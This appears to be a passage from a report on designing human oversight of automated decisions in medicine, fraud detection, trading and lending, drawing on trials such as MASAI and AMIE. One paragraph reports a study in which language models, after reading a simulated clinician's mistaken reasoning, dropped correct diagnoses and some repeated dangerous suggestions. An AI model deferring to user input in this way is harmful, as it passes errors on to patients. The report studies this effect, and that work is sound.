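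Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from Dhaka to test CoDoC with five commercial AI systems for detecting tuberculosis. CoDoC improved on three of them. With the two strongest, it did hardly any better than the software alone, even though the researchers trained the deferral rule on the same cases they used to test it, which should make any rule look better than it is. These two systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores didn't distinguish the cases where a radiologist would have helped.

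*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reports a similar limit in mammography. It models software that clears the lowest-scoring images, recalls the highest-scoring ones and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The combination did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the software alone, because the software was much more accurate than the radiologists.

CoDoC can handle scores that are consistently too high, because it learns from real outcomes what each score means. It fails if that meaning changes. For example, a new scanner might shift the scores so that the software's mistakes fall outside the range CoDoC learned to defer, and CoDoC would then send clinicians the wrong images until someone retrained it. It would also go wrong if the clinicians changed, although in the British data it improved on every reader, including those whose opinions it hadn't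 learned from.

All of these results come from replaying old records. The clinicians made their judgements before CoDoC existed, on the usual mix of images. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the software might read them differently, so a live trial is needed to confirm the gains.

A person's own first answer can also help predict whether the person or the algorithm is right. In an experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people recruited online estimated how likely defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. A learned policy compared each person's estimate with an algorithm's to determine whether to show the person the algorithm's estimate. It made the right choice 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% when the advice appeared at random. People who received advice this way were more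 accurate overall than people who always saw it. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the defendants who did break the terms (51% against 42%). A bank that copied this approach would need to check that the errors it added didn't cost more than the ones it avoided.

### Deferral when reviewers are scarce

If a bank has more worthwhile reviews than time to do them, it should rank cases by expected gain per minute. A review expected to gain $40 in 20 minutes is worth $2 a minute, so it should come after one expected to gain $15 in three minutes, which is worth $5 a minute.

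Reviewers also differ in skill. If two investigators each have time for one case, the better investigator for the first case may be needed more on the second.

| Chance of being right | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator A | 95% | 90% |
| Investigator B | 90% | 60% |

A system that handles cases one at a time gives Case 1 to A, the better choice for that case, and leaves Case 2 to B. Together they get an average of 1.55 of the two cases right. Giving Case 1 to B and Case 2 to A raises the average to 1.80.

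*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies this idea to fraud detection. Its system, DeCCaF, learns when to defer, then assigns cases across the whole team at once, within limits on how many each person can take. The experiments used simulated investigators, but real ones get tired, learn and leave, so a bank would need to keep updating its estimates of their skill.

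Miscalibrated scores can direct scarce staff to the wrong cases. If the software is overconfident about business payments, few of them will reach an investigator, and less risky payments will fill the queue instead. A bank with spare staff could compensate by reviewing more payments of every type, but a bank without them has to remove one case for each case it adds, so it needs scores that mean the same thing for every type of payment.

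### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on selecting cases by score comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second can see the first's assessment.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas, but only after first looking at the images without them. The researchers told them to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software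 failed to produce a score, the woman received standard screening.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, checked the safety of this arrangement after about 80,000 women had joined. They found that the score separated the women very effectively:

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
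|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading is therefore much more likely to be useful at a score of 10 than at a score of 3.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

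| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

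The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers had decided in advance to consider the new arrangement acceptable if it led to at most 20% more of them. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but didn't establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on material from *The Lancet*, overstates this by saying that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

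MASAI tested several changes at once, so its results don't show how much the selection rule achieved by itself. Most of the saving in work came from giving over 90% of the women one reader instead of two. But removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers, so the extra ones were probably found because of the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues had hoped that high scores would make radiologists more alert and low scores would make them less likely to raise false alarms.

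The radiologists also used their own judgment. They were told to recall nearly all the women in the highest-risk group but recalled only 38.9%, according to Hernström and colleagues. If the software had recalled the group automatically, many more healthy women would have had further tests.

The trial didn't test whether a hospital could stop reading the lowest-scoring mammograms, though the table of scores may make that tempting. At 50 readings an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, the radiologists spent about 100 hours reading these mammograms for each of the six cancers they found. The software has no information about symptoms such as a lump, which led to the recall of some women with scores below 10. Gommers says in the ecancer article that the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

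A score threshold can also produce a different workload from the one planned. The manufacturer had set up the software to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% received a 10. If a tenth had, the radiologists would have had about 1,500 more second readings. A hospital that adopts the MASAI arrangement should check the workload on its own patients before it reduces its staff. The trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly experienced. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

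### Why reviewers need a random sample of unflagged cases

In the fraud example, nobody looks at the 989,110 payments a day that the software doesn't flag. The bank can work out from its alerts that 8.3% are fraud, but it can't work out that the software catches 90% of all fraud without knowing how many frauds the software missed. Customers will report some missed frauds, such as payments from a stolen card, but nobody is likely to report successful money laundering. If criminals find a method that gets low scores, losses will grow while the review queue looks normal.

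Measuring a system only by the cases people have already found can be misleading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. Judged only by the first figure, the new version would have seemed better at finding cancer in general. Some interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so no software could have flagged them all. But Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

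To find errors in the cases that the software would otherwise handle alone, people should review a random sample of them. If reviewers choose the cases themselves, the sample will mostly contain the kinds of error they already expect.

The sample has to be large when the event is rare. Suppose investigators spend 250 hours checking 3,000 unflagged payments and find no fraud. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or about 990 missed frauds a day. The software might then be catching fewer than half of all frauds instead of 90%.

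The bank can find more missed fraud in the same hours by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed frauds are among the 20,000 payments just below the threshold. A random sample of 2,000 from that group would contain about six frauds, and the bank could multiply by ten to estimate the group's total. It should spend the remaining time on a random sample of the other payments, even though most days that sample will contain no fraud. Without it, investigators would never see the payments the software rates as safest, and a serious fault there could go unnoticed for months.

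## Choosing the moment of human review

Choosing the right cases for review achieves little if the reviewer gets to them too late. A reviewer can judge a case before seeing the machine's output, see the output from the start, check the decision before it takes effect, step in while the system is carrying it out, or reconsider it on appeal. Later reviewers often know more about the case but can change less of the outcome.

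### How much time a person has

A review can prevent harm only if the reviewer finishes before the harm becomes irreversible:

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(act) < T(harm)

T(harm) is the time from the machine's error to the point where nobody can undo its effect. The other three are the times a person takes to notice the error, work out what to do, and do it. Time a case spends in a queue counts towards detection.

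Suppose prescribing software proposes ten times the correct dose at 2 p.m., and a nurse is due to give the drug at 3 p.m. The order waits 35 minutes before a pharmacist opens it. The pharmacist needs 5 minutes to find the error and 10 more to reach the doctor and change the order, so the correction is made 10 minutes before the dose is due. If the order waits 50 minutes instead, the patient gets the overdose, although the pharmacist works just as fast. A hospital should therefore look at its longest waits, because the average can be 35 minutes even when one order in ten waits an hour.

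The table compares five decisions, with rough times for illustration.

| Decision | When the harm becomes hard to undo | Time a person needs | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program's faulty order | Milliseconds, when another trader's order matches it | Seconds to notice, minutes to find the cause | Set limits beforehand |
| An instant payment to a fraudster | Seconds to minutes, when the fraudster moves the money on | About 5 minutes | Delay suspicious payments |
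| A wrong drug order | Minutes to hours, when the patient receives the dose | 15 minutes, plus the queue | Check before the drug leaves the pharmacy |
| A missed tumour on a screening scan | Weeks to months | About a minute, plus days in a queue | Read the scan before sending the result |
| A wrongly refused loan | Days to weeks, when the applicant loses the house or car | About 20 minutes | Review before the refusal, or quickly on request |

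People can't review decisions much faster than they already do. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) uses cognitive scientist Allen Newell's time scale of human action, on which a deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second and a task takes minutes to hours. Training might cut a fraud check from five minutes to four, but not to ten seconds. When a system decides faster than a person can review, designers have to delay the decision's effect or have people decide in advance.

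Staffing can also delay review. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes a hospital where software checked injured patients' brain scans for bleeding. During the day, radiologists saw the results immediately. From midnight to 8.30 a.m., trainee doctors wrote preliminary reports without them, and a senior radiologist added them in the morning. If a trainee missed a bleed at 1 a.m., the software's results could not help correct the report until then.

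### Judging first or seeing the machine's answer first

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the machine's output forms an independent first judgement and can still change any part of the decision. However, the reviewer must read every case in full, and may then stick to their first answer. Showing the output alongside the case can save effort but risks anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive.

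*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists an AI's assessment from the start with showing it after they had recorded a provisional reading. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and the other eight recorded their own reading first.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional reading |
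|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once followed it more often. The effect came mostly from less urgent findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). The extra agreement hardly changed accuracy, and the study was too small to detect a difference of one percentage point. Accuracy is a weak measure here, as in the insurance fraud example, because only 7% of the findings were present.

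The radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's took about as long as the others but made little use of the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI's. A clinic that asks for an independent first reading may therefore be paying for AI advice that its staff ignore.

Doctors in a later trial were much more willing to change their answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's opinion before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two.

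The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. The others scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, though seeing the AI's opinion first led to better scores on the final diagnosis and next steps. On those parts, the second group's scores rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. The AI alone scored about 90%, higher than either group scored with its help.

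The physicians may have changed their minds more than the participants in the other study because they had more to gain, since the AI performed much better than they did, and because their system criticised each diagnosis instead of only displaying a flag. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) also found that doctors often changed their diagnoses, in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. Five junior hormone specialists diagnosed difficult cases, then saw a more accurate AI's answers. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, although they sometimes adopted the AI's mistakes too. Seniority may also matter. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts, whose standing rests on their own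 judgement.

Software can also be anchored by a physician's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently even when it was given the physician's answer. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, and 3% of the time if it hadn't. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases. When the models first read the reasoning of a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis, they included the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 for the worst model. Some also repeated dangerous suggestions. The researchers told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, which recovered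 much of the lost accuracy.

A second opinion adds little if it already incorporates the first, so the software should record its answer before it receives the reviewer's. Having the reviewer also answer before seeing the software's result takes extra effort, which seems most worthwhile when the software's errors are serious and the reviewer has evidence that could reveal them. As a compromise, the MASAI trial showed the software's score at once but made its marks available only after a first look at the images.

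### After the output and before its effect

A reviewer can approve, change or refuse the system's output before it affects the patient or customer. Under UK regulators' draft guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if the review happens before the decision takes effect. Such review takes up the reviewer's time and delays the decision. Reviewers may also approve without reading, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

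A reviewer can check the machine's work after it finishes. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this asynchronous review with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, that was not allowed to give patients a diagnosis or personal medical advice. The chatbot questioned a patient by text, then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor later read the note and the conversation, made any necessary edits, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

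Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the chatbot's job under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors didn't know who had questioned the patient, and independent doctors rated the results.

| | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
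| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an automated grader | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality rated good after supervision | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Supervising the AI took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations took in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than supervising the human groups, probably because the AI wrote longer notes. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say this probably made them look worse than they are.

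The supervisors' edits did not reliably improve the AI's work. The independent doctors rated its diagnoses as better after editing in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. The ratings may understate the benefit of the edits, since supervisors also corrected invented details and added warnings about when to seek urgent care. But they could not contact the patient directly, so if the chatbot had failed to ask about an important symptom, their main option was to request another consultation.

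In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, under a different kind of oversight. AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses before any doctor had approved them, but a doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it. Within five days, 98 of the patients had an appointment with one of the clinic's clinicians. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they clarified or corrected something three times. With only 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%.

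Live supervision of this kind occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, so it loses the time that asynchronous review saves. Clinicians also received the conversation and a summary to review before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 survey responses they reported having no chance to read either. A clinic that relies on review before an appointment has to reserve time for it.

Google has since begun a larger test, a nationwide randomised study with the telemedicine provider Included Health. Google announced the study in February 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026), and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

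Banks can create time for human review by holding a payment. British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have been able to hold one for up to four business days after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Under EU rules, an instant payment in euros must arrive within ten seconds, which is too short for a person to investigate, so software has to make the first decision.

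Holding a payment can harm honest customers. At the higher threshold in the earlier fraud example, a bank that held every flagged payment would delay about four legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, and some customers might miss a rent deadline or lose a house purchase. A hold can also fail to stop fraud when the fraudster has persuaded the customer to insist that the payment is genuine. The investigator should therefore use the time to find independent evidence, such as who owns the receiving account, rather than just ask the customer to confirm.

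### While the system is acting

A person who monitors a system as it runs can stop an action before it happens. This takes constant attention, and it fails when the person gets distracted or the harm grows faster than they can respond. Vedadi and colleagues describe a medical chatbot called Mo. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Review within 15 minutes may be soon enough for advice about a rash, but a patient told the wrong dose of a painkiller could take it within a minute.

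Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because people could not stop its system in time. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

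Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Knight's staff missed the early signs, spent too long diagnosing the problem, and then took an action that made it worse. They could have stopped all trading without knowing the cause, but the firm had no adequate procedure for responding to such an incident.

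A faster human response would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, stocks it had bought or sold by mistake, at an average rate of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, about $150 million would have built up even if a trader had noticed, understood and stopped the problem within one minute. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control. An enforced limit would have stopped the orders in about a second at the average rate.

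### Decisions made in advance

Knight's $2 million limit was a human judgement about risk, made before the emergency. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory. Software can apply such a judgement at its own speed, as long as the limit blocks orders.

Pre-trade limits reject orders that are too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's total allowance. When Knight failed, US rules already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have these automatic controls, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty. EU regulators also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all their outstanding orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, and it may also cancel orders that were meant to reduce risk. A firm should decide beforehand who may use the switch and at what loss, so that they can act without first finishing an investigation or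 finding a senior manager.

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index normally stops the stock market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. Falls of 7% halted trading on four days in March 2020. A halt gives people minutes to examine a problem that trading programs would otherwise make worse in milliseconds, but it also prevents investors from selling when they have good reasons to.

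A limit that only displays a warning is much weaker than one that blocks the action. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without having to read them all. The system had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order. British regulators later found that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

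Payment companies now set similar limits for AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf. Under the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, a customer who is present approves the exact items and price, while a customer who will be away signs instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price and a deadline. Stripe offers payment tokens that restrict an agent to one seller, a maximum amount and a limited period.

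Such limits should cover total spending as well as each purchase. An agent with a limit of $200 per purchase and no daily limit could get stuck in a loop, buy something every minute and spend $12,000 in an hour without breaking its instructions. Knight's losses built up in much the same way, through millions of small orders. Spending limits also don't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing, so the customer still needs a way to cancel or return a purchase.

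### Appeals

An appeal can bring in new documents and a different reviewer, who may work outside the organisation that made the decision. It can restore money or reverse a refusal, but it cannot give back the months a patient spent without treatment. Much of the burden falls on the person who appeals, and most people never appeal.

The table shows the earlier Medicare Advantage figures alongside KFF's figures for 2023 on plans sold through the US government's HealthCare.gov website. The insurers selling these plans denied 19% of claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks.

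| | Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | HealthCare.gov plans, claims |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that people appealed | 11.7% | Under 1% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 81.7% | 44% |
| Reversals per 1,000 denials | About 96 | Fewer than 5 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because claims usually come after treatment. But in both, at least nine in ten denials stand, whether or not they are correct.

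Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal a quarter of these and always win. That leaves 75 wrong denials in place. If a doctor reads the records before denials are issued and prevents 60 of the 100 errors, and patients appeal a quarter of the other 40, only 30 remain. The insurer could also help more patients by making appeals easier, but those corrections would still come late.

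Medicare Advantage insurers generally have up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal about treatment a patient has not yet received, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. A month may be an acceptable wait for a hearing aid, but not for treatment of a growing cancer. Nick van Terheyden, the Cigna patient with the disputed blood test, waited seven months for an independent doctor to reverse the denial. During an appeal, the same rule can produce the same error for other patients, and it will continue to do so even after the appeal succeeds, until someone changes the rule or retrains the model.

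## Deciding how much weight the reviewer's judgement carries

A reviewer who gets the right case in time may still disagree with the software, so the organisation has to settle beforehand whose answer counts. Lenders differ widely on this. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied companies that buy credit recommendations from an outside supplier. Some required staff to follow the recommendations strictly. Others allowed small departures, or larger ones if a senior manager approved.

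### From a comment to a joint decision

The table lists six strengths of intervention for an insurer whose software refuses claims it classifies as fraudulent. A false positive is an honest claim refused, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim paid.

| Reviewer's power | What happens if the reviewer disagrees | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | The decision stands, with a note on the file | No change unless someone acts on the note | No change unless someone acts on the note |
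| Request for a second look | The case waits for another person | Fewer, if that person is accurate | Fewer, if that person is accurate |
| Adjustment within limits | The reviewer moves the score by up to, say, 10% | Can change only near the threshold | Can change only near the threshold |
| Override with reasons | The reviewer's decision replaces the software's | Fewer or more, depending on the reviewer's accuracy | Fewer or more, depending on the reviewer's accuracy |
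| Veto over refusals | The insurer pays the claim | Fewer | More |
| Required agreement to refuse | The insurer does not refuse the claim | Fewer | More |

Letting the reviewer veto a decision (human on the loop) and requiring the reviewer's agreement (human in the loop) produce the same errors as long as the reviewer looks at every case.

The earlier example of 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, shows how much the rule matters when the software uses its lower threshold. Suppose a reviewer who read every claim would recognise 80% of the frauds but also suspect 20% of the honest claims. Suppose also that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the software's.

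| Rule for refusing a claim | Frauds refused | Honest claims refused |
|---|---|---|
| The software decides | 90 | 495 |
| The reviewer decides | 80 | 1,980 |
| Both must suspect fraud | 72 | 99 |
| Either one is enough | 98 | 2,376 |

This reviewer is worse than the software on both counts, but giving the reviewer a veto would spare 396 honest claimants while letting 18 more frauds through. For sepsis, a hospital would probably prefer the last rule, so that a nurse can call a doctor without waiting for an alert. A veto helps less if the reviewer tends to suspect the same honest claims as the software.

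### Averaging two estimates

When the decision is a number, such as a credit limit, the reviewer's judgement can carry partial weight. Let *w* be the weight on the human's estimate and 1 − *w* the weight on the machine's. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. The standard deviations of their errors, which measure the errors' typical size, are *h* for the human and *m* for the machine. The correlation *r* is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. The average squared error of the combined estimate is then:

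w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to *w* and set it to zero:

w = (m² − r·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2r·h·m)

Suppose a loan officer and a program each estimate how much a business can safely borrow. The officer's typical error is $15,000 and the program's is $10,000. For one applicant, the program's estimate is $50,000 and the officer's is $80,000.

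| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the officer | Combined limit | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | $59,200 | $8,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | $54,300 | $9,800 |
| 0.67 | 0 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The officer is less accurate than the program in every row, but still improves the estimate in the first two. The best weight for the officer's judgement reaches zero when the correlation equals *m*/*h*, which is 10/15 here. Above that correlation, the formula gives a negative weight, and the lender should use the program's figure alone.

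Independent information can therefore matter more than seniority. Suppose a senior officer has a typical error of $12,000 but works from the same accounts as the program, so the officer's errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the program's. Combining their estimates reduces the typical error to about $9,800. It would fall to $8,900 if the program's estimate were combined with that of a new colleague who has a typical error of $20,000 but has visited the business and makes errors unrelated to the program's. This is another reason to have the reviewer judge a case before seeing the program's answer.

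The formula is a poor guide when its assumptions fail. If an officer is always $5,000 too generous, the lender can subtract $5,000, but it can't easily correct an officer who is generous only to friends. Rare events are also a problem. If a pharmacist knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, that should settle the matter, however little weight the pharmacist's judgement would carry on an average day. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, which is wrong for a drug that is deadly in excess.

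Using a single weight for every case can also hide the cases where people help most. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives a method for finding them. In its main example, it looks for groups of chest X-rays where radiologists' opinions add to what eight leading algorithms can predict. A hospital could give its radiologists' opinions more weight on those images and less on the rest.

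### How radiologists weighed an AI's predictions

Most organisations show the reviewer the machine's answer and let the reviewer decide how to combine it with their own judgement, rather than calculating a weight for each. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well this works with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some cases from the X-ray alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had only the X-ray. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the pooled opinion of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

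The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists'. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, reducing the gap between their answers and its own by 18%. This improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI gave an intermediate probability.

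Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. They estimated how strongly the radiologists responded to each source of evidence, where 1 means giving it full value. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. (These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so they need not add up to 1 like the weights in an average.) The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

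Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would only have wasted some of its value. The harm came from radiologists treating the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual rate, the radiologist, giving the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, raises the estimate to about 59%. But if X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist usually get much higher predictions from the AI, a prediction of 30% is reassuring, and the estimate should have fallen below 50%. In 21.5% of the readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent would have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction.

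Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read which cases. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should take part in about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol later argued for a clear separation of roles, according to a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA (2025).

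That conclusion may be too strong for other kinds of AI. The algorithm dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, whereas physicians in the earlier GPT-4 trial scored higher after reading the AI's opinion. Agarwal and colleagues also found that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases should go to radiologists working with AI, so better training could change the conclusion.

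The weight reviewers give their own judgement also changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of them to accepting nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking; the rejection rate doesn't show which. If a hospital sets no rule, each patient's radiologist decides how much weight to give their own judgement over the software's.

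### What lenders gained and lost from discretion

Costello and colleagues tested limited adjustment in an experiment with 428 lenders, which were suppliers that let business customers pay later. An outside company's neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. From 30 November 2018, a random half of the lenders also had an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the limit within a set range.

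Lenders with the slider departed from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the late-payment rate on their loans fell by 13% more than the control group's. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the software probably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

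Late payment got worse among customers with many competing suppliers. The lenders may have accepted this risk to win business, since their total orders rose by 68% more than the control group's. The abstract of the journal version, *Machine plus man* (2020), mentions only that the effects were stronger in competitive markets. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not register their comparisons of customer groups in advance. One researcher also sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the recommendations.

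People did worse when they competed with the software instead of adjusting its output. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those assessed by people. People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complicated ones.

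This is consistent with the slider experiment, where people helped most with obscure companies, because an application can be complicated even when the software has all the relevant facts. A person has no obvious advantage in combining forty known numbers, but a supplier who has dealt with a small firm for years may know something that isn't in any database. Lenders often send their hardest cases to a person, and these results suggest that they should first ask whether the person has information the software lacks.

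*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a much stronger form of discretion at a Chinese lender to small businesses. The company had let its AI decide alone, but brought loan officers back in 2023 because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to refuse too many applicants. An officer now reads the AI's recommendation, talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers also lent larger amounts for longer, at an average interest rate of 14.5% instead of the AI's 18.2%.

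The officers' changes raised profit on 52% of the loans, but on average they reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a minority of loans did very badly. Officers added more value when they used information the AI didn't have, such as a son's offer to help with the interest. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, had fallen behind their colleagues in approvals, or were probably tired.

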